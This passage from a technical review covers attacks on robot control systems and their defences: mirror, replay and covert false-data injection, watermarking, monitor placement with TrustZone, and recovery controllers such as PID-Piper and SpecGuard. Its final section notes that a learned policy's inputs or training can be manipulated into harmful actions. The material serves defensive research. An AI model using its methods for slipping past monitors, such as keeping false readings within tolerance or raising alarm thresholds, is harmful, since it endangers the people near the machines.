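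Both attacks were tested on a TurtleBot 3, a small research robot, as it followed a wavy path at about 0.02 m/s. Reversing the turns produced a mirror image of the path, and halving the speed produced a path half the size. The errors in the controller's log were the same as in a normal run, and only an overhead camera showed where the robot had really gone. The attacker had to know the form of the equations and the robot's starting pose, but not its mass, its wheel size or the controller's settings.

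The controller in this test received the robot's estimated position but apparently not the laser scans used to compute it. With the scans, it could have checked them against a map of the room. Few rooms are mirror-symmetric, so the furniture would have revealed the attack, like the wall in the cart example.

### An encrypted link from Atlanta to Tokyo

Encryption does not necessarily prevent these attacks. In *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System*, Kwon, Kawase and colleagues (2024) connected two identical two-joint arms. An operator in Atlanta moved one arm by hand, the other arm, in Tokyo, copied the movement, and the operator felt the forces that the Tokyo arm met.

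The link used ElGamal encryption, which lets a controller multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. This property, called malleability, protects the controller's secrets, but it also lets an attacker multiply an encrypted number by −1 without knowing its value. Under this attack, the Tokyo arm turned left when the operator turned right. When the arm hit a metal block, the attack also reversed the contact force.

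Gravity protected the joint that raises and lowers the arm, because reversing the joint's movement would have given the arm's weight the wrong sign. Kwon and colleagues note that this protection disappears if the arm compensates for gravity locally. An attempt to double the movement failed visibly. Doubling is inconsistent with the arm's equations, and because the encryption works with whole numbers, halving an odd number produced values far outside the normal range.

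The experiment shows that the mathematics works on real arms, but it is weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could carry out the attack. The researchers put the attack inside their own control system. They also did not try to get past the VPN on their link, which would normally reject altered messages. Because a person moved the Atlanta arm, no two runs were identical, so the researchers could not compare errors across runs as in the earlier experiments. The obvious remedy is to authenticate every message, which stops anyone without the key from changing it. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* still lists real-time detection of false data injection in teleoperation as a high-priority gap.

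### Replay and covert attacks

Mirroring is one of several attacks that hide a false movement behind believable readings. Another is the replay attack, which feeds the controller readings from an earlier run and requires no knowledge of the robot's mechanics. It works only while the old readings match the ones predicted by the controller, as when a robot stands still or repeats a cycle.

In a covert attack, the attacker adds commands, calculates the movement they will cause and subtracts it from the readings. The attacker can choose almost any movement but needs an accurate model. Suppose an attacker adds 1.5 m/s² to the cart's acceleration and subtracts the displacement predicted by a model that is 5% off. The error left in the readings is 3 cm after one second and 14 cm after two. A mirror attack needs no such calculation, which is why Ueda and Kwon consider their attacks more practical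 than covert ones.

### What no monitor can detect

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) treats all these attacks in one framework. It shows that no monitor can detect an attack on a linear system if the resulting readings could also have come from a normal run, possibly one with a different starting state.

A simple case is a position sensor that reads 0.30 m too high from the first sample on. Its readings are identical to those of a healthy cart that started 0.30 m further along. Ueda's definition is stricter because it assumes the controller knows where the robot started.

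The condition can be written with the matrices of the cart model. An undetectable attack u exists if some motion x, not zero throughout, satisfies

x' = Ax + Bu

0 = Cx + Du

at every moment. Here B describes how the attack enters the motion and D how it enters the readings. The second equation requires the extra motion and the false readings to cancel exactly. In a linear system, effects simply add up, so the attacker can add this hidden motion to any normal run without changing what the monitor receives. The mirrored cart fits the pattern. Reversing a command of 0.50 m/s² amounts to adding −1.00 m/s², which displaces the cart by −0.45 m in the first second, and the mirrored report adds 0.45 m back.

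Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the dynamics, such as a majority vote among sensors, can't detect any attack on the motion.

The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the whole model and the true state at all times, so it describes the worst case. It helps defenders choose what to protect, because whether a hidden motion exists depends on which signals the attacker can alter. Securing one more sensor can remove it.

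### A secret signal in the commands

Replayed sensor readings can't reflect the controller's current commands. In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed using this to detect replay attacks. The controller adds a small random signal, called a watermark, to its commands, and the monitor checks whether the sensor readings show the robot responding to it.

Suppose a cart that takes speed commands is holding its position. At each step of 0.1 seconds, the controller secretly adds either +0.02 or −0.02 m/s to the command, which moves the cart 2 mm to one side or the other. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) gives the residual for this kind of check. For the cart it is

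r = z' − z − 0.1(u + e)

where z and z' are two successive position reports, u is the ordinary command and e the secret addition. During a replay, the reports contain the response to an old watermark. Without noise, four steps might look like this:

| Secret addition now | Expected movement | Replayed movement | Residual | Residual × sign of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | +2 mm | +2 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm |
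| − | −2 mm | +2 mm | +4 mm | −4 mm |
| − | −2 mm | −2 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm |
| + | +2 mm | −2 mm | −4 mm | −4 mm |

The last column averages −2 mm, whereas with true readings it would average zero. If noise gives each residual a standard deviation of 5 mm, no single step is conclusive, but the standard deviation of the average over 100 steps is only about 0.5 mm. The replay is therefore clearly detectable after 10 seconds.

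The watermark keeps the robot from ever holding quite still. Doubling it would cut the detection time to about 2.5 seconds but make the cart jitter twice as much. Even a small jitter may be too much for a surgical robot with a 1 mm limit. In an example from *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016), the watermark raises a combined measure of error and control effort by 40%. The evidence left by a replay fades to nothing without the watermark, but adding it keeps the evidence from falling below a minimum that rises in proportion to the watermark's variance. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the choice of watermark as an optimisation problem that weighs detection against performance.

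A watermark also fails to detect a mirror attack, which makes that attack worse than replay. If the secret addition should move the cart 2 mm to the right, the attack moves it 2 mm to the left and reports the 2 mm to the right that the monitor expects. Ueda and Kwon also conclude that a watermark would not reveal the attack on their mobile robot. Pasqualetti and colleagues had already proved more generally that injecting a test signal does not change which attacks are undetectable in a linear system.

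### When the camera agrees with the other sensors

Adding another kind of sensor helps only if the attacker can't falsify it too. In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) simulated a drone that used a camera to follow a ground vehicle or land on it. The drone located the vehicle by a square marker on it. The attacker could alter both the camera images and the data from the other sensors, and made them indicate the same false position. That position moved away from the true one no faster than the drone's equations of motion allowed.

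The drone strayed up to 3 m while following the vehicle. While trying to land, it strayed 1 m before the vehicle left the camera's view. A chi-squared test and a neural network each raised alarms in about 1% of time steps, the same rate as without an attack.

Falsifying the images alone was much less effective. With a deviation of 0.4 m, the chi-squared test raised an alarm in 79% of time steps in one task and 65% in the other, because the images did not match the other sensors' readings. Attacks that began with a large enough jump were also easier to detect, with detection rates rising to between 26% and 79%, depending on the task and the detector.

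Forging images was fairly easy in the simulation because the attacker only had to move and resize the vehicle and its marker in front of a stored background. A cluttered, changing scene would be harder to forge, although Khazraei and colleagues suggest that generative neural networks could produce the false images.

An independent sensor therefore needs its own path to the monitor, like the overhead camera in *ViSTR-GP*. It doesn't have to be precise to reveal a mirrored run. The cart was 1.90 m out of place after two seconds, so a sensor accurate to 10 cm would have revealed the error almost at once. But an attacker who knows about the sensor can change the size of the movement by 1% instead of reversing it. The attack then becomes an ordinary stealthy one, with an error that stays within the sensor's tolerance.

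The sensor must also measure something that the symmetry changes. When an arm's base turns left instead of right, the motor needs the same torque at the same speed, so a power meter would probably show nothing unusual. The owner has to pay for the hardware and also for installing the sensor, calibrating it and protecting its connection.

### Signatures and disguised signals

Ueda and Kwon propose a software-only countermeasure. The robot calculates a secret function of its true position and sends the result along with its readings. The controller applies the same function to the reported position, and a difference between the two results reveals the attack.

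The function has to be lopsided. The sum x² + y² would be a poor choice, because it is the same for a position and its mirror image, and doubling the position always multiplies it by four. An attacker could easily correct for that. Ueda and Kwon's example is

x⁴ + y⁴ + (x − 50xy)² + (xy − 5y)²

This gives about 0.010 at x = 0.10 m and y = 0.02 m, and about 0.050 at the mirrored position, where y = −0.02 m. No fixed factor or constant corrects the difference everywhere.

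An eavesdropper can eventually learn the function from the positions and results that the robot sends. An attempt using 150 samples from the wavy path, about three seconds of driving, failed because the samples covered too little of the room. In a simulation where the robot followed a spiral that covered the area much better, the eavesdropper's normalised error was 0.26 after 150 samples and 0.059 after 1,000. Ueda and Kwon therefore recommend changing the coefficients before every run.

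This isn't obviously better than an ordinary authentication code, which also relies on a shared secret but is designed to keep eavesdroppers from learning it. The signature's advantage is that it changes smoothly, so small differences caused by noise don't look like an attack. Both methods fail if the attacker controls the onboard computer that calculates them.

*Two-Way Coding in Control Systems Under Injection Attacks* (Fang, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) instead suggests making the robot look like a different machine to an attacker on the link between it and the controller. Each end of the link mixes commands with readings before sending them and separates them on arrival, so the controller and robot work as before. An attack designed for the real robot can then produce a detectable mismatch.

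The coding takes little computation, but an attacker who watches the link for long enough can identify the disguised machine and design the attack for it. In some cases the coding still ensures that the attack's effect dies away. The theory covers linear systems with one command and one reading. Fang and colleagues did not examine mirror attacks, and the coding would probably not stop one, because reversing both mixed signals still reverses the motion of a linear machine that starts from zero.

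### Quantities that nobody measures

Some attacks leave no mismatch even though the attacker falsifies no readings, because the monitor has no equation for what the attack changes. The best figures come from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore that researchers attacked 36 times over four days. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Cho and colleagues in which invariants that software mined from the plant's normal data flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks. The rest affected stages without meters or stayed within normal variation.

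Concealment does little to explain why these attacks leave no mismatch. According to *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019), the attackers usually did not try to hide what their commands did to the plant.

Nijsse and colleagues detected more attacks when they used more invariants. In their own audit, they grouped the attacks into 35 and detected 12 with five invariants and 20 with nine. They counted an attack as detected if more than 1% of its samples broke an invariant. With nine invariants, up to 0.51% of samples in a stretch of normal operation also broke one. At one sample every five seconds, 0.51% is about one violation every 16 minutes.

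Invariants that don't come from software can also have gaps. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a 2016 event at which teams attacked a water plant protected by invariants built into its controllers. The monitor detected 10 of 18 attacks immediately and missed the other eight, one because no invariant covered the chemical properties of the water and several because those attacks did not disturb the process.

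Checks on robots can miss attacks in similar ways. The RAVEN II screen, for example, would miss a sudden twist of the instrument. An attacker can also lower a welding robot's current without disturbing its path, and every check on its joints, torques and position will show a normal run.

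## Where the monitor runs and what happens after an alarm

An attacker who can rewrite a drone's autopilot can change one stored number to raise the monitor's threshold so high that no flight will reach it. The attacker then doesn't need to keep false readings small or mirror the drone's movements. A monitor is only as trustworthy as the data it reads and the processor that runs it. Even an intact monitor only raises an alarm, so the robot also needs a safe way to respond.

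### Four places to run a monitor

| Where the monitor runs | It still works if the attacker | It fails if the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the control program | Disturbs sensors from outside the robot | Can alter the program |
| In a protected part of the controller | Replaces the control software | Falsifies the sensors it reads or exploits a flaw in the protected software |
| In the interface hardware next to the motors | Takes over the whole control computer | Rewrites the hardware's own software or sends harmless-looking commands towards a wrong target |
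| On a separate computer with its own sensors | Takes over the whole robot | Reaches the second computer or stays within its sensors' tolerance |

Running the monitor inside the control program is the cheapest option because it needs no extra hardware. SAVIOR and the monitor of Choi and colleagues both share a flight controller with the autopilot, so they have access to every reading and command. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid robot security, lists a partial defence against tampering. In every cycle, the robot checks an authentication code for its Kalman filter's parameters, and it enters a fail-safe state if the code doesn't match. This protects the parameters but not necessarily the program that uses them.

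Many modern microcontrollers have a protected area that ordinary software can't read or change, and a monitor can run there without a second chip. *CyFence* (2025) uses such an area to monitor a car's anti-lock brakes. It compares the system's output with limits derived from control theory, and the added computing time was negligible.

The interface hardware converts digital commands into motor currents. A monitor there checks each command after the control computer can no longer alter it, so the RAVEN II screen would have to run there to prevent commands from being changed between checking and use. The hardware also needs protection. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, lists signed firmware, hardware interlocks and remote attestation, in which a device proves to another computer which software it is running.

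A separate computer gives the strongest protection if it has its own sensors, such as the overhead camera in *ViSTR-GP*, and its own way to stop the robot. An attacker who controls the robot can discard a stop signal that passes through the robot's controller. But separation alone isn't enough. The mobile factory robot described by Zhu and colleagues had a dedicated safety controller, but researchers could replace its program over the network.

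### How Janus protects its detector

Janus, the detector from Longari and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano, runs the momentum observer in a protected part of an industrial arm's controller. Such arms usually have two controllers. The high-level one is an ordinary computer that turns the robot's program into target joint positions. The low-level one is a microcontroller that adjusts the motor torques to reach those targets.

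Janus assumes that an attacker can replace all the ordinary software on the low-level controller. The attacker may be an outsider who gets in through the routers that vendors use for remote maintenance, or an insider with a USB stick. Either one can change the gains, falsify readings as the software processes them, or alter the output to the motors. Janus also assumes that the sensors, motors and high-level controller are trustworthy, so it does not cover attacks that change the arm's programmed task.

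Janus relies on TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides a chip into a "secure world" and a "normal world". The hardware prevents software in the normal world from accessing memory or devices that belong to the secure world. Detection works as follows:

1. The chip starts in the secure world, which assigns memory and sensors to each side and sets a timer.
2. The control software runs in the normal world and moves the arm.
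3. When the timer runs out, the chip suspends the control software and starts the detector. The control software can't prevent this, because its own interrupts have lower priority.
4. The detector reads the joint positions and motor currents directly from the sensors, calculates the residual and compares it with the threshold.
5. If the residual is below the threshold, the detector resets the timer and the control software continues. Otherwise, it stops the motors and halts the controller until someone restarts it.

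The control software receives the protected readings only through the secure world, so it can't alter them before the detector uses them.

On a development board, one check took 1.408 milliseconds, including 0.012 milliseconds to switch between the two worlds. The check would take up 14% of the 10-millisecond cycle used in the simulations, but it would not fit into the RAVEN II's 1-millisecond cycle. A controller with too little time can run the check every few cycles, which delays the alarm.

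The basic detector, which caught 47 of the 56 simulated attacks, was slowest to detect altered gains on a straight path. It raised the alarm after 7.24 seconds, when the arm had strayed 88 mm. Straight movements were the hardest to monitor because the joints turned slowly.

The simulations probably overstate how well the detector works. Its threshold rises steadily during each movement, and after ten seconds it is 50 times as high as at the start. The attacks appear to have begun near the start, since one alarm came 9.38 seconds into an attack during a ten-second run. An attacker who waited until late in the movement could cause a much larger residual without triggering an alarm.

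It is also unclear how well the protected version would detect false motor commands. The observer's formula uses the torque from the low-level controller, which the attacker may have taken over. The protected version instead calculates torque from the measured motor current. Because this torque fits the motion even when the command is false, the detector would have to compare it with the torque the planned motion requires. Longari and colleagues describe the high-level controller's output as the trusted reference, but they never tested the complete system on a real arm.

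TrustZone has had security flaws too. Longari and colleagues attribute the known ones to bugs in particular software rather than to the technology itself, but a factory whose controller runs that software would still be exposed to them.

### Choosing a safe response

| Response | Surgical tool in tissue | Drone in flight | Arm beside a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Prevents a jump, but tissue may still move against the tool | Stopping the motors causes a crash | Usually the safest choice, unless the arm has trapped someone |
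| Hold the last safe state | Works for a brief false command if the position readings are correct | Requires reliable measurements of tilt and position | Keeps the arm in place but leaves the motors powered |
| Ignore the suspect sensor | Requires a second measurement of the same joint | Often possible, because several sensors overlap | Requires a second measurement of the same joint |
| Switch to a backup controller | Could keep the tool still until the surgeon takes over | Can continue the flight or land | Could move the arm slowly away |

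A drone in flight can't stop safely by cutting its power. If its motors stop at a height of 20 metres, it hits the ground about two seconds later at roughly 20 m/s. Repeating the last motor commands isn't safe for long either. A hovering drone that tilts by 5 degrees and stays tilted drifts almost 4 metres in three seconds.

Many drones therefore land when something goes wrong. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) warns that the drone may land somewhere dangerous or be captured by the attacker. Capture may even be the purpose of the attack. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) cites Iran's claim that it used a cyberattack to force down an American RQ-170 surveillance drone.

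An arm can usually stop, but not instantly. If it moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², it travels another 10 cm before stopping. It also needs mechanical brakes, because without them it drops when the power goes off. If the brakes lock while the arm is pressing on someone's hand, the hand stays trapped, so the arm may have to back away before they lock.

Restarting the controller, as Janus requires after an alarm, may not remove the attacker. A restart clears the working memory, but if the attacker has changed the stored software, the controller loads the altered version. Signed firmware can prevent this if the controller starts only software with a valid signature.

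Stopping a machine also stops production. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier defence that disables every command it can once it detects an attack. Other researchers use a fallback controller but have to assume that it is immune to attack. Oliveira and colleagues' method steers the system into a group of states in which the vulnerable commands can't occur. For example, if an attacker can start a conveyor whenever a part is on it, the factory could continue with operations that keep the conveyor empty.

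The method allows some production to continue under attack, but at reduced capacity. The more commands an attacker can trigger, the fewer safe states remain, and the route to them must also avoid vulnerable states. The method assumes that engineers have already identified the safe states and that the system detects the attack as soon as the false command takes effect.

Not every response has to be all or nothing. Command scaling, for example, slows an arm gradually as suspicion grows.

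### How false alarms stop a robot

An automatic response gives an attacker a reason to trigger the alarm. If a drone lands whenever its monitor detects a false GPS signal, an attacker can send one when the drone is over the place they want it to land. On the RAVEN II, about 12% of simulated runs with harmless tampering set off the predictive screen, so an attacker could interrupt an operation without making the arm jump.

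Ordinary weather can have the same effect. Dash and colleagues simulated a drone in a 15 km/h wind with three detectors, one of them SAVIOR's. The detectors raised false alarms in 15–20% of missions, and the unnecessary recovery manoeuvres lengthened missions by more than 10% on average. Adding a second check for errors that persisted over several time steps reduced the share with false alarms to 5%. Each detector was tested on only 20 missions, so this is a reduction from three or four missions to one.

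The second check makes accidental recoveries less likely, but an attacker who falsifies a sensor for several time steps should still satisfy both checks and trigger one. The recovery must therefore be safe even when the attacker chooses its timing.

### PID-Piper

Most drone recovery systems use a simplex architecture, which has two controllers. The normal controller flies the drone until an alarm switches control to a recovery controller designed to prioritize safety. In one of the first such systems for drones, Choi, Kate and colleagues replaced the readings from attacked sensors with predictions from a linear model. This could prevent an immediate crash but rarely got the drone to its destination.

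Dash, Li and colleagues (2021) designed *PID-Piper* to let a robot complete its mission despite an attack. They had noticed that the normal PID controller overreacts to false readings. In one test, false position errors of up to 0.2 metres made it command roll angles between −10 and 20 degrees on a straight flight.

PID-Piper adds a neural network that imitates the PID controller but reacts less strongly to false readings. It works in four steps:

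1. Before any attack, the network learns from 24 recorded missions to predict the PID controller's output.
2. During a flight, both controllers calculate commands, but the drone follows only the PID controller's.
3. A CUSUM test adds up the differences between the two outputs. If the sum passes a threshold, the drone follows the network's commands instead.
4. When the two outputs agree again, control returns to the PID controller.

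False readings affect the network less because it gives less weight to readings that suddenly differ from recent ones. Dash and colleagues also removed inputs that amplify small errors, such as the raw GPS values. During a GPS attack, the network's roll angle was off by an average of 0.86 degrees. The PID controller's error in a similar test was 8.09 degrees.

The evaluation compared PID-Piper with three earlier methods in 30 simulated missions with attacks and 30 without. A mission counted as successful if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination.

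| | Control invariants | SAVIOR | Software sensors | PID-Piper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked missions completed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Ended too far away | 4 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Crashed or stalled | 26 | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| Unnecessary recoveries without an attack | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Missions lost to those recoveries | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The comparison is unfair to the control-invariant monitor and SAVIOR, which were built only to detect attacks. Dash and colleagues added the recovery function. On three real vehicles, PID-Piper completed about 87% of attacked missions. In simulation, it failed mainly when attacks came near the end of a mission, leaving too little time to correct the course.

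PID-Piper's published false-positive rate of 0% counts only missions that failed because of a false alarm. By the usual definition, it raised at least three false alarms in about 90 minutes of flight, or one every half hour. Its advantage is that these alarms did little harm, because the drone kept flying under the other controller.

### DeLorean

PID-Piper works only if most of the readings remain correct. DeLorean, the system that Dash and colleagues introduced in 2022, first identifies the attacked sensors and then replaces only their readings:

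1. During normal flight, it records the vehicle's state in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle.
2. After an alarm, it discards the current window, which may contain false readings, and goes back to the previous one.
3. It checks which quantities are changing more abruptly than in normal flight. If the roll angle and turn rate are both affected, for example, it suspects the gyroscope.
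4. Starting from the last trusted state, it uses the commands and a dynamics model to calculate the present values of the affected quantities.
5. A recovery controller flies the vehicle with these calculated values and the readings from the remaining sensors.

Ignoring every sensor would be simpler but would leave the vehicle without feedback. In one test with false GPS and accelerometer readings, a drone that ignored all its sensors climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 and later landed 15 metres from its target. On a similar flight, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its planned path during take-off and landed it at its destination.

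The simulated success rates show how much depends on the number of attacked sensor types:

| Sensor types attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | All sensors ignored | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

When all five sensor types are under attack, DeLorean has no readings left to use and performs no better than the method that ignores every sensor. Predictions can replace sensors only for a while, because the position error grows over time. If the model misjudges acceleration by 0.05 m/s², the calculated position is off by 5.6 metres after 15 seconds. The tests limited each attack to a range of 200 metres, which probably helped, because a moving vehicle could leave the affected area before the error grew too large.

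A slow attack can also corrupt the trusted recordings. In one simulation, a false reading that grew gradually went undetected for a whole window and moved a drone 3.28 metres off course. DeLorean still recovered the drone, but a longer undetected attack would give recovery a worse starting point.

### SpecGuard

A drone can fly dangerously even if it reaches its destination. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) give an example in which an earlier recovery controller prevented a crash but let the drone sink to 15 metres, below its required minimum of 25. SpecGuard trains a neural network to follow rules like this altitude limit during recovery.

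The network learns by trial and error in simulation, and its reward depends on how well it obeys 12 rules. For the rule that the drone must stay more than 5 metres from obstacles, the reward is 1 beyond that distance. At a smaller distance d, it is

reward = 2 / (1 + e^(−k(d − 5))) − 1

where k determines how quickly the reward falls. With k = 1 per metre, the reward is −0.46 at 4 metres and −0.91 at 2 metres, so the network learns that a narrow miss is worse than a slight violation. When Dash and colleagues rewarded the network only for obeying or breaking each rule, it committed about 25% of the possible violations even without an attack. With the graded reward, it committed none.

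In a second stage, a simulated attacker learns to defeat the network while the network learns to resist the attacks. DeLorean's method of reconstructing the vehicle's state keeps the false readings within a range the network can handle. During a real flight, SpecGuard takes over after an alarm and hands control back when the attack ends.

SpecGuard recovered the vehicle in 92% of simulated missions with obvious attacks and 90% with stealthy ones. It caused no collisions, even in failed recoveries. Five earlier methods, including PID-Piper and DeLorean, succeeded in 37.5–46% of missions with obvious attacks.

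The same group had reported much higher rates for its earlier systems. PID-Piper completed 83% of simulated missions in its own tests and every mission with one attacked sensor type in DeLorean's tests, but at most 46% in SpecGuard's. The earlier studies left out obstacles or allowed a final error of 10 metres, while SpecGuard's tests included city streets and indoor spaces and allowed an error of only 5 metres. More than 80% of the earlier methods' failed recoveries ended in collisions. A success rate therefore depends as much on the test's difficulty as on the method's quality, and SpecGuard's 92% could fall in surroundings its designers didn't simulate.

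The evidence from real vehicles is thin. SpecGuard succeeded in 18 of 20 missions with a drone and in all 20 with a rover. It increased the drone's processor use by 15%, about twice the increase from DeLorean. It assumes that only one sensor is under attack and that the attacker can't change the vehicle's software. The researchers produced the false readings in software, as in the tests of PID-Piper and DeLorean, instead of using real sound or radio interference.

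### Recovery since 2025

A recovery system for false sensor readings may be useless against false motor commands. *ARMOR* (2025) trained a neural network to control a drone despite sensor attacks. It completed an average of 88% of missions under five types of attack, without a crash. *ASGARD* (2026) then tested the same approach against altered commands:

| Average result | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|
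| Success with one command channel attacked | About 50% | 95% |
| Crashes with one command channel attacked | 36.5% | 0% |
| Success with all channels attacked | 0% | 67% |
| Crashes with all channels attacked | 100% | 10% |

ARMOR's poor results are unsurprising, since its designers trained it to handle false readings. But the results show that a recovery controller also needs a reliable connection to the motors. If an attacker alters every command sent to the motors, the controller can't fully control the drone, even with a perfect estimate of its position.

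*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) corrects commands that could become unsafe without initially assuming that any particular sensor is reliable. This is meant to avoid deciding too early which sensor is false. The method worked on a real drone during a sensor attack, but its theory covers only linear systems, and the test needed a simplified model of the drone.

Drones in a swarm can help one another recover from an attack. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulated false satellite-navigation positions that drifted by up to 1 cm/s for 400 seconds, leaving them 3.6 metres off. A few drones had an independent position reference, and the others worked out their positions from measured distances between drones. This reduced the error to 0.45 metres for the drones with a reference and 0.56 metres for those without. The benefit depends on having some trustworthy references.

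Most recovery controllers still need someone to choose a safe destination before take-off. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues proposed letting a multimodal language model choose a landing site from the drone's camera images, for example an empty roof instead of a crowded one. A separate program would check that the site was safe and within reach. The proposal was still untested in 2025. It would also create a new vulnerability, because an attacker could use false images to influence the choice of site.

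### Use outside laboratories

Some of the underlying techniques are already in everyday use. Commercial arms have used momentum observers to detect collisions, and the PX4 autopilot ignores sensor readings that differ too much from its predictions.

The evidence for complete systems comes from research. Janus's detector ran on a development board, and the recovery controllers ran in simulators and on the researchers' own vehicles. Urbina and colleagues' 2016 survey for NIST is not binding on manufacturers. None of this work shows whether any company sells a robot with a physics-based attack detector or whether any regulator requires one.

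False alarms may be a practical obstacle. PID-Piper started an unnecessary recovery in 3 of 30 attack-free missions, and all three ended harmlessly. At that false-alarm rate, a delivery company with 1,000 similar flights a day would see about 100 unnecessary recoveries, and each would have to end harmlessly too.

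## Monitoring robots driven by learned policies

Most drones and factory arms run on controllers that engineers wrote, so a monitor can use the controller's equations as well as the robot's. A learned policy has no such equations. The largest learned policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Their inputs are camera images, a written instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and usually the robot's joint positions, and their outputs are movements. Many VLAs output a short series of movements, called an action chunk, at a time. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and the VLA then computes a new one from new images. An ordinary controller typically converts the movements into motor torques.

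### Three kinds of check

| Check | What it compares | With a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics check | Motion and motor commands | Still works |
| Controller check | Motion and goal, linked by a known controller | Works only below the policy |
| Path check | Motion and a programmed or recorded path | Works only if the path repeats |

The dynamics check still works with a new policy because the arm's mass and gears don't change. The controller check, which Choi and colleagues' control invariants use, needs a formula that predicts the robot's motion from its goal. Engineers have such a formula for "roll to 30 degrees" but not for "put the cup on the shelf". They can still apply the check to the conventional low-level controller, which should move each joint to the position the policy requested.

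A second copy of the policy could partly replace the missing formula. If the two copies produced different movements from the same inputs, someone might have altered one copy's stored weights or its output. Many policies sample their movements at random, so both copies would need the same random numbers. The comparison can't reveal an altered input image, because both copies would turn it into the same harmful movement.

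To see what happens to the path check, suppose people teach an arm to pick up a cup behind a bottle. Half of them guide the gripper past the bottle on the left and half on the right, each time 8 cm from its centre. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that learn such alternatives and sample from them. With such a policy, the arm may go left on one run and right on the next.

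The average of the recorded paths runs straight through the bottle, and the standard deviation beside the bottle is about 8 cm. A limit of three standard deviations therefore accepts any path within 24 cm of the average. A run that knocks the bottle over has a deviation of zero, so it looks more normal than any successful run. Separate recordings for left and right would solve this case, but not if the cup and bottle move between runs.

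The dynamics check works equally well on both routes. If an attacker subtracts 5 N·m from the shoulder torque command, the residual is about 5 N·m whichever route the arm takes.

According to *ATAAT* (2026), natural variation in robot trajectories also causes false alarms in detectors designed for other kinds of neural network. The paper adapted two of these detectors to robot policies, and they wrongly flagged 18.4% and 62.5% of normal behaviour.

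### Contact and walking

Even the dynamics check is less effective when the robot touches things, as it must in many tasks for learned policies. One of Xu and colleagues' test robots wipes up a spill. If such an arm presses a towel onto the table with 10 N at a horizontal distance of 0.7 m from its shoulder, the contact adds 7 N·m to that joint's residual. If the alarm threshold is set high enough to allow wiping, the check will also miss an attack that adds the same amount to the residual.

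A walking robot makes and breaks contact several times a second. If a 50 kg four-legged robot trots on two feet at a time, each supporting foot carries about 245 N. When a foot lands 10 cm in front of the knee, that load puts about 25 N·m on the knee joint. A momentum observer with a gain of 50 per second and a threshold of 5 N·m would raise an alarm if the foot landed 5 milliseconds earlier than predicted. A foot descending at 0.5 m/s covers 2.5 mm in that time, so a slightly raised paving stone could trigger the alarm. A real foot takes its load more gradually, so the stone could be a little higher before it triggered the alarm.

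*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* confirms that soft ground, slips and impacts produce large residuals even without an attack. A possible remedy is to run a detailed simulation alongside the robot and compare their movements. The survey rates this approach at about level 3 out of 9 for technological readiness, meaning proof of concept. In a related project, researchers used differences between a simulated and a real quadruped to recognise unusual terrain. A security monitor would have to distinguish such terrain from an attack.

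The survey names three high-priority gaps:

- **Detection that follows the gait.** The survey wants an alarm within 250 milliseconds (half a trotting cycle), detection of more than 90% of attacks on control signals, and false alarms in fewer than 1% of gait phases. If each half-cycle counts as a phase, that target still allows a false alarm every 25 seconds. No dataset of attacks on quadrupeds exists to train such a detector. An attacker could also wait for a change of terrain, when the threshold has to be looser.
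- **Detection of false data injection.** Residual detectors typically catch only 35–75% of these attacks on robots, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The survey proposes using invariants specific to walking. For example, the forces on the feet of a 50 kg robot standing still must add up to about 490 N, and the legs must swing in a physically possible order.
- **Safe recovery.** An emergency stop on the stairs can make the robot fall. The survey cites a finding that uncontrolled falls end at about three times the impact speed of a controlled descent, which means roughly nine times the energy.

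Two-legged robots have similar problems with contact and balance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that cybersecurity receives less attention than physical safety.

### Correct execution of a harmful action

Suppose a kitchen robot is holding a knife when its policy outputs a command to open the gripper. The gripper opens, and the load on the arm falls by the weight of the knife, as it would in any normal release. The dynamics check raises no alarm because the motors did what the policy commanded. An attacker can cause such an action by altering the policy's inputs or training, without tampering with any motor command or joint reading.

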